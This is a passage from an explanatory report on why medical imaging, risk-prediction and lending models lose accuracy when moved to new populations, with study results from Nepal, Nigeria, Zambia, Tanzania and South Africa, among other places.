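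A tester who has no diagnoses can compare the model's scores or the images with those from the original site. In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) found that comparing scores worked better for detecting a change in prevalence, and comparing images worked better for detecting a change of scanner. With 250 mammography examinations, comparing scores caught only 25% of the scanner changes, while most methods of comparing image features caught at least 80%. A hospital that monitors only the share of patients flagged could therefore miss the effect of a new scanner or mistake it for a rise in disease.

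### Different rules for the right answer

Two hospitals can label the same X-ray differently, so a model trained at one may seem less accurate at the other even when its predictions are no worse.

Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020) argue in *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction* that this explains most of the trouble with chest X-ray models. They trained models on four large collections from the United States and Spain, containing over 200,000 X-rays, and tested them on one another's data. Models that detect an enlarged heart or fluid in or around the lungs performed best across collections. Models that detect pneumonia or "infiltration", a loose term for hazy patches, did much worse on some collections. The researchers had chosen the best threshold for each test set in advance, so misplaced thresholds could not explain the poor results.

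They reasoned that a change in the images alone should not leave accuracy intact for over half of the findings and make it erratic for the rest. That reasoning is not conclusive, because a poorer image could hide a faint patch and still show a large heart. They have more direct evidence from other teams that relabelled images from one American collection. The new pneumonia labels agreed so poorly with the originals that the F1 score was about 10%.

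*No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) describes how this could happen between countries. Developers often use a language model to turn radiologists' reports into labels for the images. If the language model is less accurate in Spanish than in English, images from Spanish-speaking hospitals will have less accurate labels, and an image model trained on those labels will reproduce the errors.

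A change in labelling rules can affect any performance measure, including the AUC. A tester can suspect this cause when the model fails on some findings but not others and adjusting the threshold does not help. One group of doctors can then check by relabelling a sample from both places under the same rule. In lending, the effect may be simpler. A model trained to predict payments 30 days late will overstate the risk if the new lender counts only those 90 days late, but it may still rank borrowers well.

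### People whose outcomes nobody records

A model can learn only from people whose outcomes are known, and someone selected those people. Castro and colleagues give the example of a skin-cancer dataset with biopsy results. Doctors order a biopsy only when a mole looks suspicious, so the dataset contains few of the ordinary moles that most people have. If the model were used in a phone app for the general public, cancer would be far less common than in the training data, and the model's specificity could go up or down because the healthy moles would differ from those it was trained on.

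Referral also determines how advanced a disease is when staff record it. Jones and colleagues describe ultrasound clinics in different places that scan patients at different stages of the same illness. A model trained at a hospital that sees patients late learns the signs of advanced disease, so its sensitivity at a fixed threshold will probably fall in a clinic that sees patients early. A model moved from an early-stage clinic to a late-stage one could perform better.

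In lending, approval does the selecting. Suppose a lender's applicants fall into four equal groups with these true rates of default:

| | Loan officer recommends | Loan officer does not |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | 4% | 12% |
| No salary | 10% | 30% |

The lender rejects only applicants who have neither a salary nor a loan officer's recommendation. Among approved borrowers, 8% of those with a salary default, compared with 10% of those without one. A model trained on these borrowers' records, which include salary but not the officer's recommendation, learns that a salary hardly reduces the risk of default.

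A phone lender in another country then adopts the model. It has no loan officers and lends to everyone, and its borrowers fall into the same four groups. Of the borrowers without a salary, 20% default, twice the predicted rate. Yet the AUC rises from 0.53 to 0.62, because the two groups the model can tell apart now differ more. The problem does not appear in the first lender's records, and a tester would discover it only by checking calibration on people whom the first lender would have refused.

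### Shortcuts

A hospital's mark on an X-ray can act as a shortcut, just as the rulers did in the skin photographs. Suppose developers pool 1,000 X-rays from a hospital where 30% of patients have pneumonia with 1,000 from a clinic where 2% do. A model that used only the hospital's mark to predict pneumonia would have an AUC of 0.76 on these X-rays. In a third hospital, with a different mark, its AUC would be 0.5, which is no better than chance.

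*AI pitfalls and what not to do* cites pneumonia and COVID-19 models that had learned to recognize where an X-ray came from. Such a model would perform well on new patients from the training hospitals, but its AUC would fall elsewhere. A lending model could make a similar mistake by treating a large deposit at the end of each month as proof of a job. In a country where employers pay weekly in cash, it would give lower scores to people with steady jobs.

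A model can also use the patient's race, sex or age as a cue. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* showed that models can identify patients' recorded race from X-rays. Obvious physical differences do not explain this. On mammograms, the models had an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.54 for breast density alone. If one group has more recorded disease in the training data, a model can use signs of group membership as evidence of disease, but that association may be weaker or reversed in another country.

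Yang and colleagues trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston and measured how much information about race, sex and age each one stored. Models that stored more of this information generally had larger differences between groups in how often they missed disease. This is a correlation, and the researchers point out that a model can store such information without using it. Removing the differences on Boston data did not reliably reduce them on outside data. In five of 16 combinations of X-ray finding and patient group, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair on outside data.

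Overall figures can hide a larger loss of accuracy in one group. In one test, a model from Stanford wrongly classified ill women and ill men as healthy at almost the same rate at Stanford. In Boston, that error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, leaving the women's rate 3.2 points higher. Testers therefore need to measure sensitivity and specificity for each group in the new location, at the threshold in use.

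### Why ancestry is often a weaker explanation

A model trained in Boston may do badly in Dhaka because the patients' ancestry differs, but the scanners, referral rules, common diseases and doctors who label the images differ too. Any of these other differences can reduce accuracy on its own. The simulated software update, for example, reduced accuracy even though the mammograms came from the same women.

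Even differences between racial groups in one country may come partly from equipment. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) found that an X-ray's technical settings affect how a model identifies race, and that correcting for them reduced the underdiagnosis of disadvantaged patients. In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023), a panel of experts considered a model that seemed to use bones to identify Black patients. Higher average bone density might explain this, but the panel could not tell whether the cause was biology, nutrition, environment or something about the images.

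More data of the same kind may not show why two groups differ. Jones and colleagues describe pairs of cases in which a biological difference and an unfair one produce the same pattern in a dataset. Older people have more Alzheimer's disease because age raises the risk. One racial group may have more recorded skin cancer because its members find it easier to see a dermatologist. In both cases the records show only that one group has more disease, so telling the cases apart requires knowing how the hospital collected the data.

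Jones and colleagues suggest asking whether a difference between groups would remain if everyone had the same care. If so, a model should take the difference into account. Age belongs in a model for Alzheimer's disease, and breast cancer can look different in men and women because their breast tissue differs in density. Skin colour changes how a rash looks in a photograph, so a model for skin disease needs training images of dark skin wherever its users live. South Asians have a higher risk of diabetes at a given body-mass index, which matters to a clinic in South Asia whether the reason is genes, diet or body fat.

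Researchers could separate the effects of ancestry and equipment by scanning people of different ancestry on one machine, and the same people on several machines. The results would affect what a buyer should ask for. The invented retinal dataset included 425 South Asian patients, all from European clinics. Adding thousands more from the same clinics would help if ancestry caused the problem in Dhaka, but would do little if the cause were handheld cameras or untreated cataracts.

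## How large are the gaps in medical imaging and risk prediction?

Dataset shift can raise a model's measured accuracy as well as lower it, so researchers have to measure the size of each gap.

*Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* (Chen, Li and Lin, 2026) provides the broadest measurement. It includes 171 studies, covering 209,772 patients, that reported both the patients' characteristics and the accuracy of a model that regulators had approved or hospitals were already using. The search for studies ended in January 2024. The table compares the models with clinicians who judged the same cases. P is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two were equally accurate.

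| Where the test took place | AI accuracy | Clinicians' accuracy | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| The country or city where developers built the model | 82.9% | 77.3% | < .001 |
| Another country or city | 74.1% | 76.3% | .45 |
| Any lower-middle-income country | 76.7% | 82.2% | .48 |

The 82.9% and 74.1% in the first column come from different studies, of different models for different diseases, and some diseases are harder to diagnose than others. The 8.8-point difference therefore doesn't measure how much a model's performance falls when it is used somewhere new. "Another country or city" is also a broad category that includes a model built in Shanghai and tested in Beijing, so the 74.1% is weak evidence of how well models would perform in Lagos or Dhaka.

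The comparison with clinicians is sounder because each study tested AI and clinicians on the same patients. AI led by 5.6 points in the populations it was trained on and trailed by 2.2 points in others. Chen and colleagues conclude that models lose their advantage in unfamiliar populations but still perform at a human level. The second claim is too strong, because a difference that is not statistically significant (P = .45) does not show that AI and clinicians perform equally well.

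The bottom row of the table shows that in lower-middle-income countries, a group that includes India, Bangladesh, Nigeria and Kenya, AI trailed clinicians by 5.5 points, almost exactly the size of its lead at home. Unlike the lead, the deficit was not statistically significant, probably because so few studies took place in these countries. Of the 164 studies with a known location, only about eight (4.9%) came from lower-middle-income countries, and none came from a low-income country such as Malawi or Ethiopia. With so few studies, the models could be much worse than local doctors or slightly better.

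Chen and colleagues caution that researchers in poorer countries may publish mainly their successes, and that the performance of clinicians in an overstretched hospital may be a low standard for judging a model. They still think a model no better than a clinician is worth having where clinicians are scarce. Other studies measure the change in performance directly by testing the same model on two populations.

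### Endoscopy images from Nepal

The largest drop in these direct tests is in endoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera into the stomach or bowel. In *SAGE*, Oli, Acharya and colleagues (2026) collected 1,300 images from 290 patients at Dhulikhel Hospital in Nepal. They then trained two common types of image model on each of two European collections, HyperKvasir from Norway and GastroVision from Norway and Sweden.

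They scored the models by F1, calculated as follows:

F1 = 2 × (sensitivity × positive predictive value) / (sensitivity + positive predictive value)

F1 is 1 for a model that makes no mistakes, and it is low if either sensitivity or positive predictive value is low. The model in the clinic with 1,000 visitors had a sensitivity of 90% and a positive predictive value of 25%, so its F1 was 0.39.

| Training images | Type of model | F1 on European images | F1 on Nepali images | Loss |
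|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperKvasir | ResNet-50 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.75 |
| HyperKvasir | DenseNet-121 | 0.84 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| GastroVision | ResNet-50 | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.45 |
| GastroVision | DenseNet-121 | 0.57 | 0.24 | 0.32 |

No hospital could use a model with an F1 of 0.12. It is much harder to tell how much of the loss comes from testing on Nepali patients, because the labels changed too. HyperKvasir has 23 image classes, GastroVision has 27 and SAGE has 18. Oli and colleagues matched the European classes to SAGE's with gastroenterologists' help and removed images whose class SAGE lacks. Any mismatch between the two sets of classes would count as an error by the model.

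The number of labels per image also changed. The European models choose one class for each image, while a SAGE image can have several, such as a section of the bowel, a polyp and an instrument. A model that correctly picks one of those three labels gets an F1 of only 0.5 if it is scored against all three, because its positive predictive value is 100% but its sensitivity is 33%.

Even the specialists disagreed about what the Nepali images showed. Three of them independently labelled the same 100 images, and Oli and colleagues measured their agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.51 for anatomical landmarks and 0.53 for the section of the digestive tract. By a common rule of thumb, agreement below 0.667 is too low to support even tentative conclusions.

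The images were an unusual selection. Dhulikhel could not store video of whole procedures, so its archive held only the pictures doctors had chosen to save. From these, the researchers favoured pictures that showed signs of disease or a clear landmark. The make of endoscope is recorded for only 17% of the images.

Another result suggests that the Nepali task is hard for any model. When the team trained the same two types of model on SAGE, the models scored only 0.31 and 0.44 on mean average precision, where 1 is perfect. Both scores rose to 0.51 when the team trained the models on the Norwegian images before SAGE. These scores aren't comparable with F1, but the rise shows that training on images from Norwegian patients helps somewhat in Nepal, despite the results in the first table.

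Oli and colleagues also asked five general-purpose AI models to describe the images. The best, Gemma 4 31B, averaged 0.73 on a scale of agreement with the specialists, but all five scored only 0.23 to 0.41 at naming landmarks. Nobody gave the same models European images to describe, so these scores do not measure a gap between populations. Dhulikhel's specialists could find out how much of the classifiers' loss comes from the labels by relabelling a sample of the Norwegian images under SAGE's rules.

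### Brain scans from Nigeria and other African countries

Mouheb, Mosquera Rojas and colleagues (2026), in *Do Medical Foundation Models Generalize on the African Brain?*, found no such collapse. Developers train a *foundation model* on a very large and varied dataset so that others can adapt it to many tasks. Medical foundation models have been trained mostly on North American and European scans. The researchers tested four of them on brain MRI scans and compared each with an ordinary model they trained from scratch on the same local scans.

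The first task was to tell people with dementia from healthy people, using 50 scans from Nigeria and 97 from the United States. The second was to outline brain tumours, using 146 scans from sub-Saharan Africa and 150 from the Netherlands. The Dice score measures how closely the model's outline matches the correct one. It is twice the area the two outlines share, divided by the sum of their areas, so a perfect outline scores 1.

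| Model | Dementia, AUC: Nigeria | Dementia, AUC: US | Tumours, Dice: Africa | Tumours, Dice: Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrainIAC | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| 3DINO | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| MedSAM2 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Medical-SAM2 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Trained from nothing | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.62 |

Across the four foundation models' eight comparisons, the African score is higher in three and lower in five, with differences ranging from 0.05 higher to 0.09 lower. Medical-SAM2 scored 0.13 lower on African tumours when it had only one type of MRI image. Mouheb and colleagues found no consistent direction in the differences and concluded that most of the models have no built-in bias towards the richer countries.

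The team attributes much of the usual advantage of those countries to the number of scans available. When the team added 625 further scans from the Dutch collection to the training data, BrainIAC's Dice score on Dutch tumours rose from 0.62 to 0.80. The model trained from scratch rose from 0.62 to 0.82 and no longer trailed the foundation models. These gains of about 0.2 are larger than any difference between the two populations in the table. It is reasonable to guess that 625 more African scans would help as much, but nobody has that many to add.

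This is the best evidence against the idea that imaging models generally perform worse on African scans, but it covers only part of what a buyer would need to know. Most of the results come from models that the researchers had first adapted on half of the local scans, a step that a hospital installing a finished product would skip. Only MedSAM2 and Medical-SAM2 outlined tumours with no local training, and for these the researchers used the correct outline to draw a box around each tumour, whereas a clinic would need somebody to find the tumour first.

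The dementia result is weaker still. In the Nigerian collection, the people with dementia and the healthy people differed a lot in age, so a model could have done well by estimating each person's age. With 25 scans for training and 25 for testing, a few patients can also change the AUC substantially. The researchers repeated the random split five times but did not test whether any difference was statistically significant.

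The endoscopy study found a very large gap, and the brain study found a small and inconsistent one. The studies differ in organ, equipment and labelling method, but local adaptation is probably the most important difference. Oli and colleagues used the European classifiers in Nepal without adapting them, while Mouheb and colleagues trained most of their models on African scans before testing them.

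### Risk scores for pregnancy and diabetes

Models that predict risk from a few measurements can still fail, though they avoid many of the problems of images because a blood pressure of 150 means the same on any screen. *Asian AI models fail in Nigerian maternal care* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a study from the *Journal of Future Artificial Intelligence and Technologies* of a model that sorts pregnant women by risk. The model combines three others and uses age, blood pressure, heart rate, blood glucose and body temperature, along with three figures the researchers calculated from these. They tested it on 382 records from three hospitals in south-western Nigeria.

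| | Original data | Nigerian records |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.964 | 0.865 |
| Sensitivity at 80% specificity | 95.7% | 74.5% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.045 | 0.234 |

The 95% confidence intervals for the two AUCs, 0.955–0.972 and 0.822–0.905, do not overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the fall to 0.865. As the second row shows, if a clinic accepted false alarms for one in five of the women who are not at high risk, the model would miss about 25 of every 100 women at high risk instead of four.

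*Expected calibration error* is a summary of how far predicted risks are from the truth. Testers sort people into bands by predicted risk, take the gap between the average prediction and the observed frequency in each band, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more people:

expected calibration error = Σ (people in band / all people) × |observed frequency − average prediction|

The model's predictions were off by an average of 4.5 percentage points before it was moved to Nigeria, and by 23.4 points there. With an error that large, a midwife who saw a predicted risk of 30% could have a patient whose real risk was above 50% or below 10%.

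The study's worst result was for the third of women with the highest blood glucose. The AUC in this group was 0.581, little better than chance, and the model flagged two-thirds of the women who were not at high risk. Part of this drop would occur with almost any model, because these women all have high glucose and the model loses its best means of telling them apart. Blood glucose seems to carry a lot of weight in models of this type. It was the most influential input in *Maternal health risk prediction in Bangladesh* (2026), which used similar measurements. The same thing happened to the lender whose new applicants had risks of 20% and 30%. The group was also small, about 127 women if the thirds were equal, and the confidence interval for the AUC runs from 0.430 to 0.732. The false alarms are the firmer finding, and they are what staff would see. A nurse who learned that most warnings about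 women with high glucose were wrong would soon ignore them.

Yesil describes the training data as Asian and cites Kaggle/UCI and Mendeley as the hosts, but does not name the countries. The Kaggle/UCI dataset is probably *Maternal Health Risk* (2023), a public collection of 1,013 records from clinics and hospitals in rural Bangladesh, which contains the same basic measurements. Mendeley hosts more than one possible source. *Maternal health risk data* (Hossain, 2025) has over 6,000 records from Bangladeshi health centres, and *Maternal health risk factors dataset* describes patients of Kurigram General Hospital, also in Bangladesh.

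If those identifications are right, the model moved from South Asia to Africa, and no data-rich population was involved. A Nigerian hospital therefore can't assume that a model will suit its patients just because it was trained in another poor country. The choice of dataset also mattered as much as the move. Models trained on the Kaggle/UCI records had an AUC of 0.920 in Nigeria, while those trained on the Mendeley records had 0.816. If both datasets are Bangladeshi, nationality can't explain the difference, and more likely causes are how each project took its measurements and who decided which women were at high risk.

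Older and simpler risk scores often do poorly abroad too, although the reason may have little to do with where they came from. *Cardiovascular Disease Screening Programs in Low- and Middle-Income Countries*, a systematic review, describes a study by Boutilier and colleagues in Hyderabad, India. American and British questionnaires for diabetes risk had AUCs of 0.64 to 0.67 there, and the best of the simple scores reached only 0.671 after the team retrained it on local people. A new model that the team trained on the same people reached 0.91. Since local data did little for the old scores, most of the improvement must have come from a more flexible type of model or from the additional information it used.

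*Evaluation of Diabetes Risk Models Applied to the Prediction of Incident Dysglycaemia* tested whether established diabetes scores predicted who would develop abnormal blood sugar in groups of people in South Africa, Ghana and Sweden. The scores ranked people poorly to moderately well, and their predicted risks were badly off before recalibration. This was true in Sweden too, where in one analysis the American Framingham score had an AUC of 0.65 and predicted 74 cases for every 100 that occurred. Including a European population makes this comparison more useful, because a reader who saw only the results from Ghana and South Africa could easily have taken the errors for an African problem. Some of the error must come from using a score for diabetes to predict a broader and milder condition.

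### Eye screening for people with diabetes

Software that detects diabetic retinopathy has the longest record of use in ordinary clinics in these regions, apart from tuberculosis X-ray software, which researchers have tested in many more countries. Varun Gulshan and colleagues at Google described the best-known system in 2016. They had trained it on 128,175 retinal photographs from the United States and three Indian eye hospitals, with none from Thailand.

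In 2019, Valentina Bellemo and colleagues tested a second system, from Singapore, on 1,574 people with diabetes in Zambia. Its training data included no Zambian patients. The table gives the main results for both systems. The tests used different cut-offs for what counts as disease, so each row is more informative on its own than compared with the others.

| Test | Disease to detect | Sensitivity | Specificity |
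|---|---|---|---|
| Google, two Indian eye hospitals (Gulshan and colleagues, 2019) | Moderate or worse | 88.9% and 92.1% | 92.2% and 95.2% |
| Google, Thai primary-care clinics (Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues, 2022) | Vision-threatening | 91.4% | 95.4% |
| Singapore, Zambia (Bellemo and colleagues, 2019) | Referable to a specialist | 92.3% | 89.0% |

None of these figures suggests that accuracy falls much when a system is used on a new population. The Singapore system's AUC was 0.973 in Zambia, compared with 0.936 for an earlier version on Singaporean patients. If anything, the software did better abroad, perhaps because the Zambian patients had more advanced disease, which is easier to see. In Thailand, the software's sensitivity was 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for specialists who read the same photographs, and its specificity was almost the same as theirs.

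The Thai clinics had a different problem, which was poor image quality. Emma Beede and colleagues, also at Google, watched nurses use the system in 11 clinics and published the results in 2020 as *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*. The software rejected 21% of the first 1,838 images as too poor to grade. Many clinics had no room that staff could darken, and in a bright room the pupil stays small and the photograph comes out dim. A nurse could sometimes see that the eye looked healthy in a rejected image, but the rules still required a referral, which might mean a long journey and a missed day of work for the patient.

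Sensitivity usually describes only the images that a model grades, so a rejection rate of this size can matter more than a few points of accuracy. Suppose 1,000 people attend, 100 of them have the disease, and the software rejects the photographs of 21% of both the ill and the healthy. It grades 79 of the 100 ill people, and with a sensitivity of 90% it finds 71. If everyone with a rejected photograph sees a specialist, the programme finds 92 of the 100, but 189 healthy people attend unnecessary appointments. If no one with a rejected photograph sees a specialist, the programme finds only 71, although the software's sensitivity is still 90%.

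Other failures had nothing to do with the images. Clinics had to upload the photographs for grading, and the uploads were slow. At one clinic the connection failed for two hours, and staff screened about 100 patients that day instead of 200. Some nurses discouraged patients from taking part in the trial because they knew how hard the trip to hospital would be. A laboratory test of accuracy would not have found these problems, and better training data would not have fixed them, but a lamp, a curtain or a cheaper way to see a specialist might have.

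Later results from India show that such a system can keep its accuracy in routine use. In 2025, Arthur Brant and colleagues reported on Google's software, which had screened more than 600,000 people at 45 sites in Tamil Nadu. Specialists re-read the photographs of a sample of about 4,500 patients and found that the software's sensitivity for severe disease was about 97% and its specificity about 96%. Eye hospitals in the state had supplied some of the original training data. These figures measure how well the software reads photographs, not whether fewer people go blind, which depends on how many of those it refers get treatment.

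### Skin photographs

Skin colour is the physical difference between populations that can most obviously cause errors, because the camera records it directly. In *Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set* (2022), Roxana Daneshjou and colleagues tested how well three existing models identified malignant growths in 656 photographs from Stanford's clinics in California. They had a biopsy result for every photograph and chose roughly equal numbers of patients with light, medium and dark skin.

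| Model | AUC, lightest skin | AUC, darkest skin |
|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| DeepDerm | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| HAM10000 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

DeepDerm did no better than chance on dark skin. All of the study's patients attended the same clinics and had the same reference standard, which rules out many of the alternative explanations that complicate SAGE. But the models also did poorly on light skin, far below what their developers had reported, so skin colour explains only part of the problem. The photographs were also harder to classify than usual, because doctors seldom biopsy growths that are obviously harmless.

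Louis Kamulegeya and colleagues ran 123 photographs of skin conditions from Uganda through a commercial app trained mainly on light skin. It diagnosed 21 correctly, or 17%, against about 70% in earlier tests on light-skinned patients. The drop is similar in size to SAGE's, and the comparison has a similar weakness. The Ugandan patients had a different mix of diseases as well as darker skin, so part of the drop may come from tropical infections that were rare in the training data. The cause doesn't affect a Ugandan clinic's decision about whether to use the app, since it fails either way, but a developer trying to fix it would need to know whether to look for photographs of dark skin or of tropical disease.

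### Ultrasound in pregnancy

Fetal ultrasound depends heavily on the operator's skill, and many African clinics have nobody trained to do it. Some teams have therefore built software that works from *blind sweeps*, in which a nurse or midwife moves the probe across the abdomen in a fixed pattern without looking for anything. Jeffrey Stringer and colleagues (2024) tested one such tool on 400 women in Lusaka, Zambia, and Chapel Hill, North Carolina. Novices did the sweeps with a cheap battery-powered probe. The software's estimates of how far along the pregnancy was were off by 3.2 days on average, compared with 3.0 days for trained sonographers using full-sized machines.

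This is as close to parity as any result in medical imaging, and the developers had trained the software on data from women in both cities. The result shows that a model can work in Zambia when Zambians are well represented in its training data, but not how well a model trained without data from Zambians would work there.

Carla Sendra-Balcells and colleagues (2023) came closer to answering that question. They trained a model on 1,792 patients in Spain to recognise standard ultrasound views, such as a cross-section of the fetal head, then tested it at hospitals in Egypt, Algeria, Uganda, Ghana and Malawi. The model reached an average sensitivity of 0.92 only after further training on African images. However, each country contributed only 25 patients, enough to detect a serious problem with the model but too few to rank the countries. The African hospitals also had older and simpler machines,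 so the study cannot separate the effect of the mothers from that of the equipment.

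## What has tuberculosis screening shown about using one X-ray model in many countries?

Researchers have tested tuberculosis software in more countries than retinal or ultrasound software, and have often run several companies' products on the same images. The software, known as *computer-aided detection*, gives each chest X-ray a score from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100, depending on the product. The score is not a probability, so 0.5 does not mean a 50% chance of tuberculosis. Staff ask everyone who scores above a threshold for a sputum sample and send it to a laboratory, since only the laboratory test can confirm the disease.

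That test is usually Xpert, which detects the bacterium's DNA. Researchers often add a culture, an attempt to grow the bacterium from the sample. Using these tests as the reference standard avoids the main difficulty with the Nepali endoscopy study, where the results depended on how local doctors labeled the images.

Kazemzadeh, Kiraly and colleagues (2024), in *Prospective Multi-Site Validation of AI to Detect Tuberculosis and Chest X-Ray Abnormalities*, estimate that a digital X-ray may cost less than a tenth as much as an on-site Xpert test. Programmes can therefore save money by X-raying everyone and testing the sputum of only some, but they need somebody to read the X-rays and often have nobody. Qin, Van der Walt and colleagues (2024), in *Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey*, write that radiologists are in short supply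 in the worst-affected countries and that 3.1 million of the world's estimated 10.6 million new cases in 2022 went undetected.

### WHO's target and its advice on thresholds

Health services use the software for triage and screening. In *triage*, staff X-ray people who have come to a clinic with symptoms or other signs of risk, and 10–20% of them typically have tuberculosis. In *screening*, they X-ray people who have not sought care, and usually fewer than 5% have it. These ranges come from the World Health Organization (WHO), whose *3.2.1 Summary of the evidence and rationale* adds that screening tends to find disease at an earlier stage, so a programme may need a different threshold for screening than for triage.

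WHO's target for a triage test is a sensitivity of at least 90% and a specificity of at least 70%. If 150 of 1,000 clinic patients have tuberculosis, a test that just meets the target flags 135 of them, and 390 people in total need a sputum test instead of all 1,000.

WHO (2021) conditionally recommended that programmes may use the software in place of human readers for screening and triage in people aged 15 and over. It rated the certainty of the evidence as low. Its committee had three independent evaluations of three products: CAD4TB from the Netherlands, Lunit from South Korea and qXR from India. Without knowing which brand was which, the committee set each product to a sensitivity of 90% and compared its specificity with that of the people who had read the same X-rays. Specificity varied widely from place to place for both the software and the human readers, and the ranges overlapped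 so much that the committee saw little difference between the two.

The recommendation also covers any other brand that performs no worse than those three in an external validation. By 2024 the market had grown, and WHO invited makers to submit their software for testing by FIND, a diagnostics foundation in Geneva. In June 2025 WHO approved six products, according to the announcement EATG reposted as *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025). BioSpectrum India's *DeepTek AI solution gains WHO recommendation in global fight against TB* (2025) reported that one was made by DeepTek, a company in Pune, India.

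WHO approves products but does not set their thresholds. It advises against using one threshold everywhere, and in 2021 it published a toolkit, *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters*, to help programmes choose their own.

### Five products in seven countries

Between 2021 and 2023, researchers collected X-rays from adults who had been coughing for at least two weeks and had come to clinics in India, Madagascar, the Philippines, South Africa, Tanzania, Uganda and Vietnam. They ran five products on the X-rays of the same 3,927 people, 22.8% of whom had tuberculosis. None of the products had been trained on these images.

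Across all seven countries combined, the AUCs ranged from 0.774 to 0.819. At 90% sensitivity, CAD4TB had a specificity of 73.8%, and qXR and Lunit also exceeded 70%. Vietnam's DrAid reached 67.9% and DeepTek's Genki 64.8%. A buyer who saw only these figures could reasonably conclude that three of the products met WHO's target.

Results varied by country. With the same CAD4TB threshold everywhere, sensitivity ranged from 80% in Tanzania to 95.5%, and specificity from 67% to 83.6%. Only in South Africa did CAD4TB meet both the sensitivity and specificity targets. The researchers then set a separate threshold for each country to reach 90% sensitivity. They could raise the threshold in Vietnam, South Africa and Madagascar, where specificity rose to between 76.7% and 80.9%. They had to lower it in India, Uganda and the Philippines, where specificity was then between 64.4% and 68.3%.

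At least one product met the target or came near it in every country except Tanzania, where the best result was 64%. The table shows the countries and groups for which the products performed worst.

| Group | CAD4TB's specificity at 90% sensitivity | Best product's specificity at 90% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 73.8% | 73.8% (CAD4TB) |
| Tanzania | 47.6% | 64% (qXR) |
| Women | 63.8% | 68.8% (Lunit) |
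| People with past tuberculosis | 58.2% | 58.2% (CAD4TB) |
| People with HIV | 46% | 53% (qXR) |

At a Tanzanian clinic with 1,000 patients, 150 of them with tuberculosis, CAD4TB would miss 30 cases at the shared threshold, while the target allows only 15. Lowering the threshold would reduce the missed cases to 15, but it would also flag more people who don't have tuberculosis, raising the number of sputum tests from 390 to 580.

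Tanzanian patients may have been at an earlier stage of the disease. Among people with a positive Xpert result, only 25% in Tanzania had a medium or high load of bacteria, compared with 75% in Madagascar. Lungs with fewer bacteria often look closer to normal on an X-ray.

The stage of disease can't explain all the differences between countries. In Vietnam, at each product's shared threshold, specificity was lower than average for qXR and DrAid but higher than average for Lunit and Genki. The products scored the same X-rays, so the difference must come partly from the software. The researchers suspect the training data, among other things, but lacked the information to check. In Uganda, the clinic used X-ray film until November 2022 and staff scanned the images, so the results there combine the effects of the patients and the equipment.

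The locally adjusted figures are probably a little optimistic, because the researchers chose each threshold and measured its accuracy on the same patients. They also excluded patients whose X-rays the software failed to process, 91 times with CAD4TB and 111 times with DrAid. A clinic would have to send those patients for a sputum test or send them home.

### Twelve products in South Africa

Qin and colleagues tested more products in a single country, using X-rays from South Africa's 2017–2019 national tuberculosis survey, which recruited people in their communities. The *case-control* sample included all 258 people with tuberculosis who had usable data, and 516 people chosen at random from those without the disease. The table lists half of the products and gives every threshold on a scale of 0 to 1.

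| Product | Maker's country | AUC | Threshold for about 90% sensitivity | Specificity at that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunit | South Korea | 0.902 | 0.07 | 67.7% |
| Nexus | South Africa | 0.897 | 0.48 | 67.1% |
| qXR | India | 0.878 | 0.18 | 62.3% |
| JF CXR-2 | China | 0.865 | 0.23 | 62.7% |
| CAD4TB | Netherlands | 0.84–0.86 | 0.03 | 55.7% |
| RADIFY | South Africa | below 0.80 | 0.02 | 32.5% |

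RADIFY's row makes it look better than it is, because the results are for a sensitivity of 82.6%, the closest it came to 90%. At a specificity of about 70%, it detected 43% of the people with tuberculosis, while Lunit detected nearly 90%.

A South African hospital that chose a local product would have done well with Nexus but badly with RADIFY, which was among the bottom three. Korean companies made the best product and another of the bottom three. A company's location is also a poor guide to its training population, since Nexus runs on a model from Google Research. The seven-country comparison had a similar result. At its shared threshold, the Vietnamese product DrAid wrongly flagged more healthy people in Vietnam than its average, and fewer in India.

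The case-control design affects how far these numbers apply elsewhere. A third of the sample had tuberculosis, against about 2% of the population that Qin and colleagues modelled, so positive predictive values from the sample would be far too high for a real programme. Sensitivity and specificity depend on who was included. The survey took sputum only from people with symptoms or an abnormal X-ray, so Qin and colleagues warn that both figures are probably too high. This is convincing for sensitivity, because the sample leaves out people with tuberculosis who had no symptoms and a clear X-ray, and the software would probably have missed them. The specificity figure is more likely to be too low, because the sample also leaves out healthy people with clear lungs, who should be easy for any product to classify correctly.

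### Older people, past tuberculosis and HIV

All 12 products generally did worst in older people, people who had had tuberculosis and people with HIV. The first two groups overlap because older people in these regions have had more time to catch the disease. Tuberculosis also leaves scars that look much like active illness. At a threshold of 0.5, qXR cleared 87.3% of healthy people with no history of tuberculosis but only 37.3% of healthy people who had had it. Raising the threshold for former patients helped very little. At 90% sensitivity in each group, specificity was 66.2% for people without a history and 33.0% for people with one.

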